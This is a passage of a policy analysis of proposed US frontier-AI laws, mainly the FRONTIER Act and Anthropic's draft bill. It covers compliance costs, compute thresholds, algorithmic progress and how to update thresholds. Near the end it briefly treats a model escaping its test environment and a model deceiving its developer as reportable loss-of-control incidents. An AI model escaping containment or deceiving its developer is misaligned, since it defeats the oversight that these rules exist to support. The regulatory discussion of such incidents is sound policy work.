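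Without an estimate, one can still calculate how much a given compliance cost would add to spending in each tier. A developer exactly at the $1 billion line spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development, so every $1 million of yearly compliance cost would add 0.3% to that spending. At the $10 billion line, it would add 0.03%. For the start-up in the table, which spends $100 million a year, it would add 1%, although the start-up has the fewest duties and so would probably need much less than $1 million.

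The same costs are a much larger share of revenue. At the $50 million line, average revenue is $16.7 million a year, so $1 million is 6% of it. A company arguing that the large tier is oppressive would cite that figure, while a supporter of the bill would cite the 0.3% of spending. Spending seems the better guide to whether a developer can cope, because a company that can find $333 million a year for AI development isn't relying on its revenue to fund it.

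The largest companies already do much of the required work. California's legislature found that the major developers were voluntarily writing and publishing safety frameworks, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around such frameworks. For these companies, the added burden is mostly the auditors, the verification organization and the deadlines. A company that has just reached $1 billion may have to write its first framework from scratch. California and New York both reduce the reporting work by accepting a model card, the technical summary that many developers already publish, if it contains the required facts. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, though a developer could presumably use one document for both purposes.

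OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, after opposing similar efforts earlier, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI evidently expected that it could afford to comply. But a large company can also gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals more, or from several states adopting the same rules, so its support is weak evidence of what a company a hundredth of its size would pay.

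Government fees could be significant because so few companies would share them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that only a few companies and models may currently meet the state thresholds. New York charges large developers the full cost of running its program. If its office cost $5 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million. The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only the registration system, which should cost much less. The bill doesn't specify whether a company with $1 billion in spending would pay as much as one with $150 billion.

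### Start-ups, open-weight developers, universities and foreign companies

Most AI start-ups pay for access to large models instead of training them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer under New York law. The FRONTIER Act would normally have the same effect, since it covers only entities that train frontier models. Engine, which advocates for start-ups, argues that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. They do, but indirectly. A developer might raise its prices a little to pay for audits. A more serious risk is that the Commerce Department could suspend a model on which a start-up's whole product depends. The start-up would have no right under the bill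 to a hearing of its own.

Only the few start-ups that train a frontier model themselves have direct duties. David Sacks's warning that a lower compute threshold would reach small firms is about these start-ups. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lower threshold would give them only the base duties, but they would face the same maximum penalty as a very large company.

Open-weight developers get no exemption. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the developer owes a transparency report when it publishes the weights. A company that gives its models away may have little revenue, which would keep it in the base tier even if it spends several billion dollars. That looks lenient, because nobody can recall published weights if a danger emerges. An emergency order automatically extends to modified versions of a suspended model, but it binds only the developer,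 its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights before the order could probably keep using them.

The choice between a revenue test and a spending test matters a great deal for universities. If tuition, grants and hospital income count as gross revenue, many large universities exceed $500 million a year. One that trained a frontier model would then be a large frontier developer under SB 53, with the same duties as OpenAI. New York avoids this by exempting accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 has no such exemption. The FRONTIER Act has none either. Its spending condition would keep practically every university out of the large tier, but not out of the base tier.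 If courts counted the original developer's compute when a university laboratory fine-tunes a downloaded model, a $139 experiment could expose the university to penalties of $1 million a day. An exemption like New York's would remove the problem with little loss of safety.

The FRONTIER Act treats American and foreign companies alike. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and counts revenue and spending from any country, so a Chinese developer that offered a frontier model to American customers would have the same duties as an American one. Public estimates don't yet put any foreign model above 10²⁶ operations. Once a foreign model passes that level, enforcement will be difficult. The Attorney General can sue, but a company with no offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the United States could ignore the judgment, and if it had published the model's weights,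 Americans could keep using the model. New York limits its law to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but would have the same difficulty enforcing it.

### Near the lines, and across them

Companies have a reason to stay just below a threshold, and the reason is stronger when more duties begin there. In the FRONTIER Act, the biggest jump in duties comes at 10²⁶ operations and falls on the biggest companies. A start-up that crosses that threshold takes on the two base duties, while a company with $10 billion in AI spending and enough revenue takes on all three tiers at once, because the size tests apply only to frontier developers. If the larger company kept every model just below the threshold, it would owe nothing. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations suggests that a leading company could do this without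 falling far behind, although there is no sign that Anthropic chose its training runs for that reason. Only a company that has never crossed the threshold has this option, since the Act gives a frontier developer no way to leave the category.

Companies would be less tempted to stay under the dollar thresholds. A company with $1.5 billion in spending could avoid an audit by holding its three-year revenue to $50 million, but it would have to turn away customers, and its investors probably wouldn't accept that for long. It might instead delay a launch by a few months, or let a partner sell the product and collect the revenue. To stay under the spending threshold, two companies could share the work through a joint venture that neither controls, so that each reported only its own part. The vague definition of control makes that harder to police.

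The Act tests company size on the first day of every month, which removes the long delay in the June draft. Suppose the Act has been in force for more than a year and a developer's 36-month spending passes $1 billion in February, with revenue already above $50 million. The developer becomes a large frontier developer on March 1. By May 30, 90 days later, it must have published its framework, hired an auditor and registered. After that, it may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

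Ninety days is a short time to write a first safety framework, but a company can usually predict its spending. Revenue is harder to predict. The laboratory in the table might release its first product in January and take in $60 million by the end of the month. On February 1 it would be a large developer with a popular model, no framework and no auditor. Under SB 53 it would become a large developer only in the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million.

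A takeover can move a company up two tiers within a month. If a cloud company with $15 billion in AI spending, ample revenue and no frontier model of its own bought the start-up through a holding company, the start-up would count its new parent's figures on the first of the next month and become a very large developer. It would then have 90 days to hire a verification organization, if the licensing system had been running for a year.

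Companies can also move down, because old spending drops out of the 36-month window. A developer that cut back sharply could leave the large tier and return to it two years later. The 90 days start when a developer "first qualifies", so a returning developer would apparently need a framework, an auditor and a registration on its first day back.

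## Updating the number as training gets cheaper

The FRONTIER Act retests a company's revenue and spending every month, but its compute threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations until somebody changes it. Companies can afford larger training runs each year, so more of them cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Training methods also improve, so a developer can build an equally capable model with less compute and may fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. A drafter therefore needs to know how fast training runs are growing and how fast methods are improving.

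### Larger and cheaper training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's 90% range of four to six times a year is for the average over the whole period, so growth in any one year could fall well outside it.

Growth in training compute may already be slowing, since no publicly known run has exceeded Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. Developers have been lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied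 about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so growth could slow after that unless companies use more chips at once.

Even if the largest training runs stopped growing, more companies would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations because computing keeps getting cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If rental prices fall as quickly, a run of that size, which costs $83 million today, would cost about $25 million in three years. A law written for a few rich companies would then gradually cover many others, which the law firm Orrick calls "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

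### Better methods

Suppose one model reaches a certain test score in 2024 with 10²⁵ operations, and another reaches it in 2025 with 2 × 10²⁴. The compute needed for that score has fallen fivefold in a year. Researchers call this kind of gain algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data. To measure it, they often pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. Others fit a statistical model to compute, release dates and test scores together.

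Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end, with an estimate of a little over twofold a year from small experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) falls between them. Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 and guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

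A much-used estimate of threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after t years. It will take 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 2.9 years |
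| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | Just under 7 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because there are few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line wherever it had at least three models. Comparing two models released close together can also give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

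*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a different doubt. It found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the best methods help large training runs more than small ones, part of the measured progress came from companies using more compute, and a developer that keeps its runs small will not get all of it. A given capability would then take longer to become achievable below a threshold than the higher estimates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolated to 10²³, which is still a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

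Ho also notes that when a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute, so the small model looks remarkably efficient. The FRONTIER Act seems to leave that compute out too, so the problem matters less for a law than for a researcher. For a drafter who wants to know when a given ability will appear below the legal threshold, the right estimate of efficiency gains is one that includes this shortcut, and such estimates tend to be higher.

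For planning, it is cautious to assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources with figures close to this, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Even at this rate, a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. Over two years, the compute needed would fall to a ninth, while the largest training runs would grow 25-fold if they kept to their trend. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover a growing number of unremarkable models and could miss one with the abilities that had worried Congress.

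*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It also predicts that lowering the threshold will eventually stop working. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, no compute threshold would be of much use.

### Models that came close with less

Recent models from China are a good test, because their developers have had less compute than the leading American companies. "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," said Yutong Zhang, president of Moonshot AI, quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

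DeepSeek-R1, the best-known case, came out within months of OpenAI's o1 and did nearly as well on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts its training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

The formula from the first section gives a rough pretraining compute figure for three later models. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek V4*, and its developer trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters. The model's token count isn't public, so the table uses an assumed 40 trillion.

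| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 40 trillion (assumed) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

Kimi K3 is the clearest of these examples. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, when it came out in July 2026. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in pretraining, five times DeepSeek's stated minimum. Reinforcement learning could add a good deal to the total, but unless Moonshot used an extraordinary amount of it, the third-ranked model was below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

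It is unclear from these models which efficiency estimate is right. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of Kimi K2, which came out roughly a year earlier. That gain is close to the low estimates, and it means much of the improvement between the two models must have come from more compute. Ho, writing before Kimi K3, also doubted that a company with a tenth of the compute could fully keep up, since the leaders can use most of the same techniques.

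A company can make a threshold obsolete without catching the leaders if its model stays below the threshold but reaches, some months later, an ability that was worrying when the leaders reached it. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a company finds in January that a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could help someone make a weapon, an open-weight model trained with fewer might have similar general ability by May. Epoch AI's measure relies on test scores, which are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities, but it suggests that Congress should expect a gap of months rather than years.

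### What section 3(f) lets the government change

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, assigns threshold updates to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts for the upper tiers, but the clause does not allow decreases.

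Under the same clause, each threshold should cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. In choosing a level, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the likely effect on some of the regulated companies.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its reasons. A new threshold can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation comes out, and it applies only to duties that arise from then on. A company that failed to report an incident before an increase would still be liable.

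The Act requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, which are nearly always a reason to lower the threshold, but the only response it allows is to hold back an increase. Suppose that in 2028 a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and tests show that it can give serious help with a biological weapon. Under the Act's criteria, the threshold should be low enough to cover the model, but the Under Secretary couldn't lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law. The two-year review wouldn't have to mention the problem, because it covers only whether to raise the threshold.

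A mistaken increase would also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ and then learned that models at 2 × 10²⁶ were dangerous, going back to 10²⁶ would be a decrease. The Under Secretary might argue that repealing a regulation is different from lowering a threshold, but the clause doesn't address this.

There is a case for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A start-up planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations can be sure that no official will bring it under the law halfway through, and only Congress can impose duties on companies that the original Act didn't cover. But the 180-day delay is better suited to lowering the threshold, because newly covered companies would need time to write reports and set up incident procedures. When the threshold rises, the delay would make companies keep complying for six months after the government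 had decided that they needn't.

The process is also slow. If the Under Secretary finished a review two years after enactment, took six months to write the regulation and then waited the required 180 days, the new number would take effect three years after the old one. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would by then be a twenty-seventh of what it was. The Under Secretary could start sooner, but would have many other duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, lists the threshold reviews among duties that include licensing the verification organizations and reading every incident report.

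### The wrong cross-references

Section 3(f) also contains a drafting error. It lets the Under Secretary increase the compute figure in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has no subsection (l) because its definitions are numbered from (1) to (22). The letters do match the order of the definitions. *L* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, while *o* and *v*, the letters for the large and very large developers, correspond to definitions 15 and 22. Someone evidently changed the list from letters to numbers without updating the references.

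Taken literally, the power to increase the thresholds therefore applies to nothing, and someone who opposed an increase could challenge it in court on that basis. The same error appears in the definition of a frontier developer, which requires computing power that meets the specifications in "subsection (l)". A company fighting a penalty could therefore argue that the Act never specifies how much computing makes it a frontier developer. A court would probably reject both arguments, because the intended meaning is obvious and courts usually correct clerical errors. But the dispute could delay a new regulator by months, and Congress can prevent it by correcting a few letters in the subsection references.

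The clause may contain another drafting error. When setting thresholds, the Under Secretary must consider the effect on companies subject to sections 5 and 6. The clause omits section 4, which contains the transparency and reporting duties that most covered companies would have.

### Other ways to keep a number current

Some laws let an agency raise or lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update its definition by January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original 10²⁶ would have stayed in force until it acted, a sensible safeguard against leaving the law without a threshold. But the bill's $100 million cost condition was fixed, so lowering the compute threshold would not have covered models that cost less than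 that to train.

A threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest existing training run. At one tenth of Grok 4's compute, it would now be 5 × 10²⁵. Such a rule should keep the number of covered models fairly steady and wouldn't burden companies far behind the leaders. But dangerous models would fall below it sooner than they would fall below a fixed threshold. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the threshold would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ in two years, more than any publicly known run today. One company's wasteful run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt all its smaller competitors. Whether a company was covered would depend on other companies' secret compute figures, so an agency would have to collect those in confidence and announce the threshold at intervals.

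A threshold set in dollars also corresponds to more compute as prices fall. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would generally cover models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*). At the newer-chip price used earlier, $100 million buys about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. In three years it would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ if prices kept falling at the recent rate.

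Congress could make the threshold fall automatically by tying it to a fixed level of performance, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did with that of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, the equivalent in 2026 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but at Ho's tenfold yearly gain it would be 10²⁴. A developer couldn't know whether its model exceeded the threshold unless an agency published a figure each year.

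An expiry date would put pressure on Congress to reconsider the threshold. If it lapsed after three years, lawmakers would have to vote on a new one, with better evidence than they have today. But they might fail to agree, and then the duties that depend on the threshold would lapse too. Congress could prevent this by borrowing SB 1047's safeguard, which keeps the old threshold in place until a new one passes, but that would also remove most of the pressure to reconsider.

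According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, SB 53 requires the department to recommend to the legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to change the law's definitions. The department can suggest a higher compute threshold, a lower one or a different measure. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could check it. It must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the state law's purposes, so a federal increase could lead California to raise its threshold too. The legislature must act before any change takes effect, but it can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

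An official could also designate models one at a time. In Europe, a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model below the compute threshold, and the Commission can then designate it after considering factors such as its test results, training data and number of users. Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also relies on designation. Only this design can cover a single dangerous model without covering every other model of its size. But it depends on somebody noticing the model, and a developer that files nothing is easy to overlook.

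### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Some of these designs would give an agency more power than section 3(f) does, and the courts limit how Congress can do that. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that since *Loper Bright* in 2024, an agency's reading of an unclear law prevails only if it persuades the court. The decision shouldn't threaten the power to increase the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is explicit. The Under Secretary might argue that an instruction to set each threshold at the best level implies a power to decrease it too, but a court would interpret the clause for itself, and the word "increase" is clear. The argument would probably have failed even before 2024.

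The Constitution is also unlikely to stop Congress from letting an agency lower the threshold as well as raise it. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can let the agency write rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter version, in which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies fill in the details. Section 3(f) already defines the danger, states the aim and lists what to consider, so a power to move the threshold in both directions would have a fair chance even under that version. Switching from compute to some other measure would be riskier because of the major questions doctrine.

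The rulemaking procedure is a more practical limit. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and respond to them before issuing a final one. *Legal Considerations* estimates that this takes several months to several years, and a White House review of important regulations typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived a 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. But the Act's own 180-day delay would still apply, because Congress would have written it into the statute. Congress could shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

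The simplest fix to section 3(f) would be to replace "increase" with "increase or decrease", have the review consider both, and keep the 180-day wait only for decreases. To reassure small developers, Congress could bar the Under Secretary from setting the threshold below, say, 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so the Under Secretary would also need the power to designate individual models below that limit.

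## The dispute over a 10²⁵ cutoff in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants Congress to set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations from the start instead of lowering it to that level over time. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Within days, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the bill would regulate too many companies, while AI safety advocates argued that it would be too easy on the companies it regulated. Both objections could be right, because a bill can cover more developers than the FRONTIER Act and still require less of each.

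### Which developers Anthropic wants to cover

The ideas in the draft come from a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Its duties would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

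A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations but has little revenue and a modest budget would have no duties under the framework. There is no lighter tier for small developers, so a company has either all of the duties or none. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million cutoff for inflation but doesn't mention adjusting the $1 billion cutoff. It also doesn't define "AI-derived revenue".

Anthropic wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year, but doesn't specify whether the agency could change them without Congress. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

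Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later distanced himself from the draft, saying on December 7 that some offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it, and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

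Public accounts of the draft agree on the compute threshold but leave some doubt about the company-size test, and whether Sacks is right depends mostly on that test. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the draft classifies models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, and mentions no condition on revenue or spending. But IT之家 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish still described 10²⁵ on December 4 as a threshold for large developers' models.

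### Sacks's case against 10²⁵

Sacks posted his first objection on October 17. He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected again on November 30, after Amodei called for federal AI safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

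Without a size test, the bill could cover more start-ups as the price of training falls. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $8 million to $14 million today. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the lower figure would fall to about $1.1 million in five years, which a start-up could pay from its first serious funding round. Its compliance costs wouldn't necessarily fall too. If paperwork and outside evaluation cost $2 million a year, the start-up would spend more on them than on the training run, while a laboratory with a $1 billion annual research budget would spend 0.2% of that budget.

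A start-up could cross the 10²⁵ threshold without training a large model if the law counted the original developer's compute when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model. The start-up might spend only a few hundred dollars on its own computing. Every start-up that fine-tuned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which took an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would be above the threshold. This is the easiest way to make sense of "most of Silicon Valley", since most start-ups will never train a large model from scratch.

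With the framework's size test, nearly all of this goes away. The table applies three rules to four invented developers.

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | FRONTIER Act | 10²⁵ with Anthropic's size test | 10²⁵ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $5 million | $40 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up with one very large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $12 million | $100 million | Base tier | Not covered | Covered |
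| Maker of a programming tool | 4 × 10²⁵ | $1 billion | $600 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Technology giant | 5 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion | $50 billion | Very large tier | Covered | Covered |

Anthropic's rule is easier on start-ups than the FRONTIER Act, even though its compute threshold is ten times lower. It would exempt a start-up with one very large model, while the FRONTIER Act would give that start-up base duties. Its penalties would also grow with a company's worldwide revenue, unlike the FRONTIER Act's. The developers that have duties only under Anthropic's rule are well-funded companies whose models all fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

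Cursor may be a real example. On the assumptions used earlier, Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Few people would call Cursor a frontier laboratory like OpenAI, so Sacks could fairly say that the rule goes beyond the frontier. But Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, so it can pay for an evaluator.

Anthropic's rule would probably cover about a dozen developers or fewer when it took effect. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 12 developers with models above 10²⁵, and some of them, such as Inflection, would almost certainly fail the size test. Other companies have crossed the threshold since then, but few of them can have $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

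However, Sacks wrote "eventually", and the size test gives less protection over the long term. As training gets cheaper, nearly every sizable technology company that wants its own model will be able to exceed 10²⁵. The compute condition will then exclude hardly anyone, and coverage will depend on company size. More companies are also likely to earn revenue from AI. If a payroll-software company builds an assistant into all its products, a regulator might count most of its sales as derived from AI. The $1 billion threshold for research spending is not adjusted for inflation, so at 3% inflation it would fall by about a quarter in real terms over ten years.

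These changes would bring in large software companies, though, and most start-ups would still be exempt. So Sacks's prediction might come true if one measures Silicon Valley by revenue, but not by number of companies.

A successful start-up would have a harder time because the framework has only one tier. A developer whose AI revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would take on every obligation at once. The framework gives developers six months from enactment to hire an evaluator, but no grace period to those that become covered later. Congress could fix this with a phase-in and address the fine-tuning problem by counting only a company's own compute, without raising the threshold.

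Sacks has an interest in the dispute because he invests in technology companies, and a broad rule could raise their costs. He has also argued that smaller, specialized models put pressure on the big closed-model companies by being cheaper and faster, as EconoTimes notes. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms, but his interest may explain why he focuses on how many companies the rule would cover and says less about what a regulator should do with a dangerous model.

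### How far 10²⁵ is from the frontier

The hundredfold gap that Sacks describes would exist only if leading models took around 10²⁷ operations to train. The largest publicly known training run, for Grok 4, used about half that, or fifty times Anthropic's proposed threshold. McCandlish says the gap is less than tenfold for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The gap is probably wider for Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 and guesses that a larger Anthropic model due to begin training in January 2027 might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. If Nesov is right, the ratio Sacks gave was too high for Anthropic's models at the time but could be too low for the larger model. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov lowered his earlier ones after McCandlish's disclosure.

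The size of the gap matters only if compute is a good guide to what models can do. Sacks's argument also requires that a model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute be too weak to worry about. McCandlish's disclosure weakens that premise, because some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

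His disclosure is better evidence against a 10²⁶ threshold than for a 10²⁵ one, because it would be equally true if the smallest models had taken 6 × 10²⁵ or 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If they had taken 6 × 10²⁵, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ would cover them all. The estimate for Kimi K3 is a reason to set a lower threshold, but it depends on an assumed token count.

Nesov also gives a reason not to set the cutoff too low. He guesses that new methods have made pretraining about three times as efficient since Anthropic trained Fable 5.0, so a company using them would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match that model. A cutoff of 10²⁶ would only now be getting too high if the abilities that worry Congress first appear in models of that class, but it was already too high if they first appear in weaker models.

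Anthropic doesn't treat compute as the only possible measure. McCandlish wants regulators to look beyond the size of a single training run to what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply.

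Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms, because they lower a model's loss and so bring it closer to the limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now supplies much of what models can do. A developer could keep its model's pretraining loss just above the limit and keep improving the model afterwards. Kaplan sees drawbacks of this kind that a full system would have to offset, and both proposals concern voluntary limits, so neither is a ready replacement for 10²⁵ that Congress could use.

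Anthropic has mixed interests in where the threshold is set. A lower threshold would bring more of its own models under the law, and McCandlish gave up some commercial secrecy to make the argument. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it praised the bill for sparing start-ups and smaller companies. Its own framework would also spare them, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to burden small rivals with paperwork. But a company that already publishes safety reports would find new reporting duties easy to meet. Anthropic's other interests in the bill concern what the law would require more than whom it would cover.

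### The objection that the draft is too weak

Safety advocates mostly did not criticize the 10²⁵ figure. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's leaked draft, as Hashim reports it, in the first three rows and with Anthropic's June framework in the last two.

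| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The largest developers need a licensed organization | Evaluators can certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce can order it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No explicit ban | Barred |
| Reporting loss of control of a model | Required even if nobody is hurt | Required if it causes death or injury |
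| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for loss-of-control incidents. A model's escape from its test environment might therefore count as an incident even if it did no harm. Under Anthropic's framework, the same escape would be reportable only if the model also met another condition, such as deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

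#### Who checks the developer

A developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, so an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft has no licensing requirement or professional standards for evaluators to limit this, and the Commerce Department could never add any.

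In its June framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The leaked draft evidently left out both ideas.

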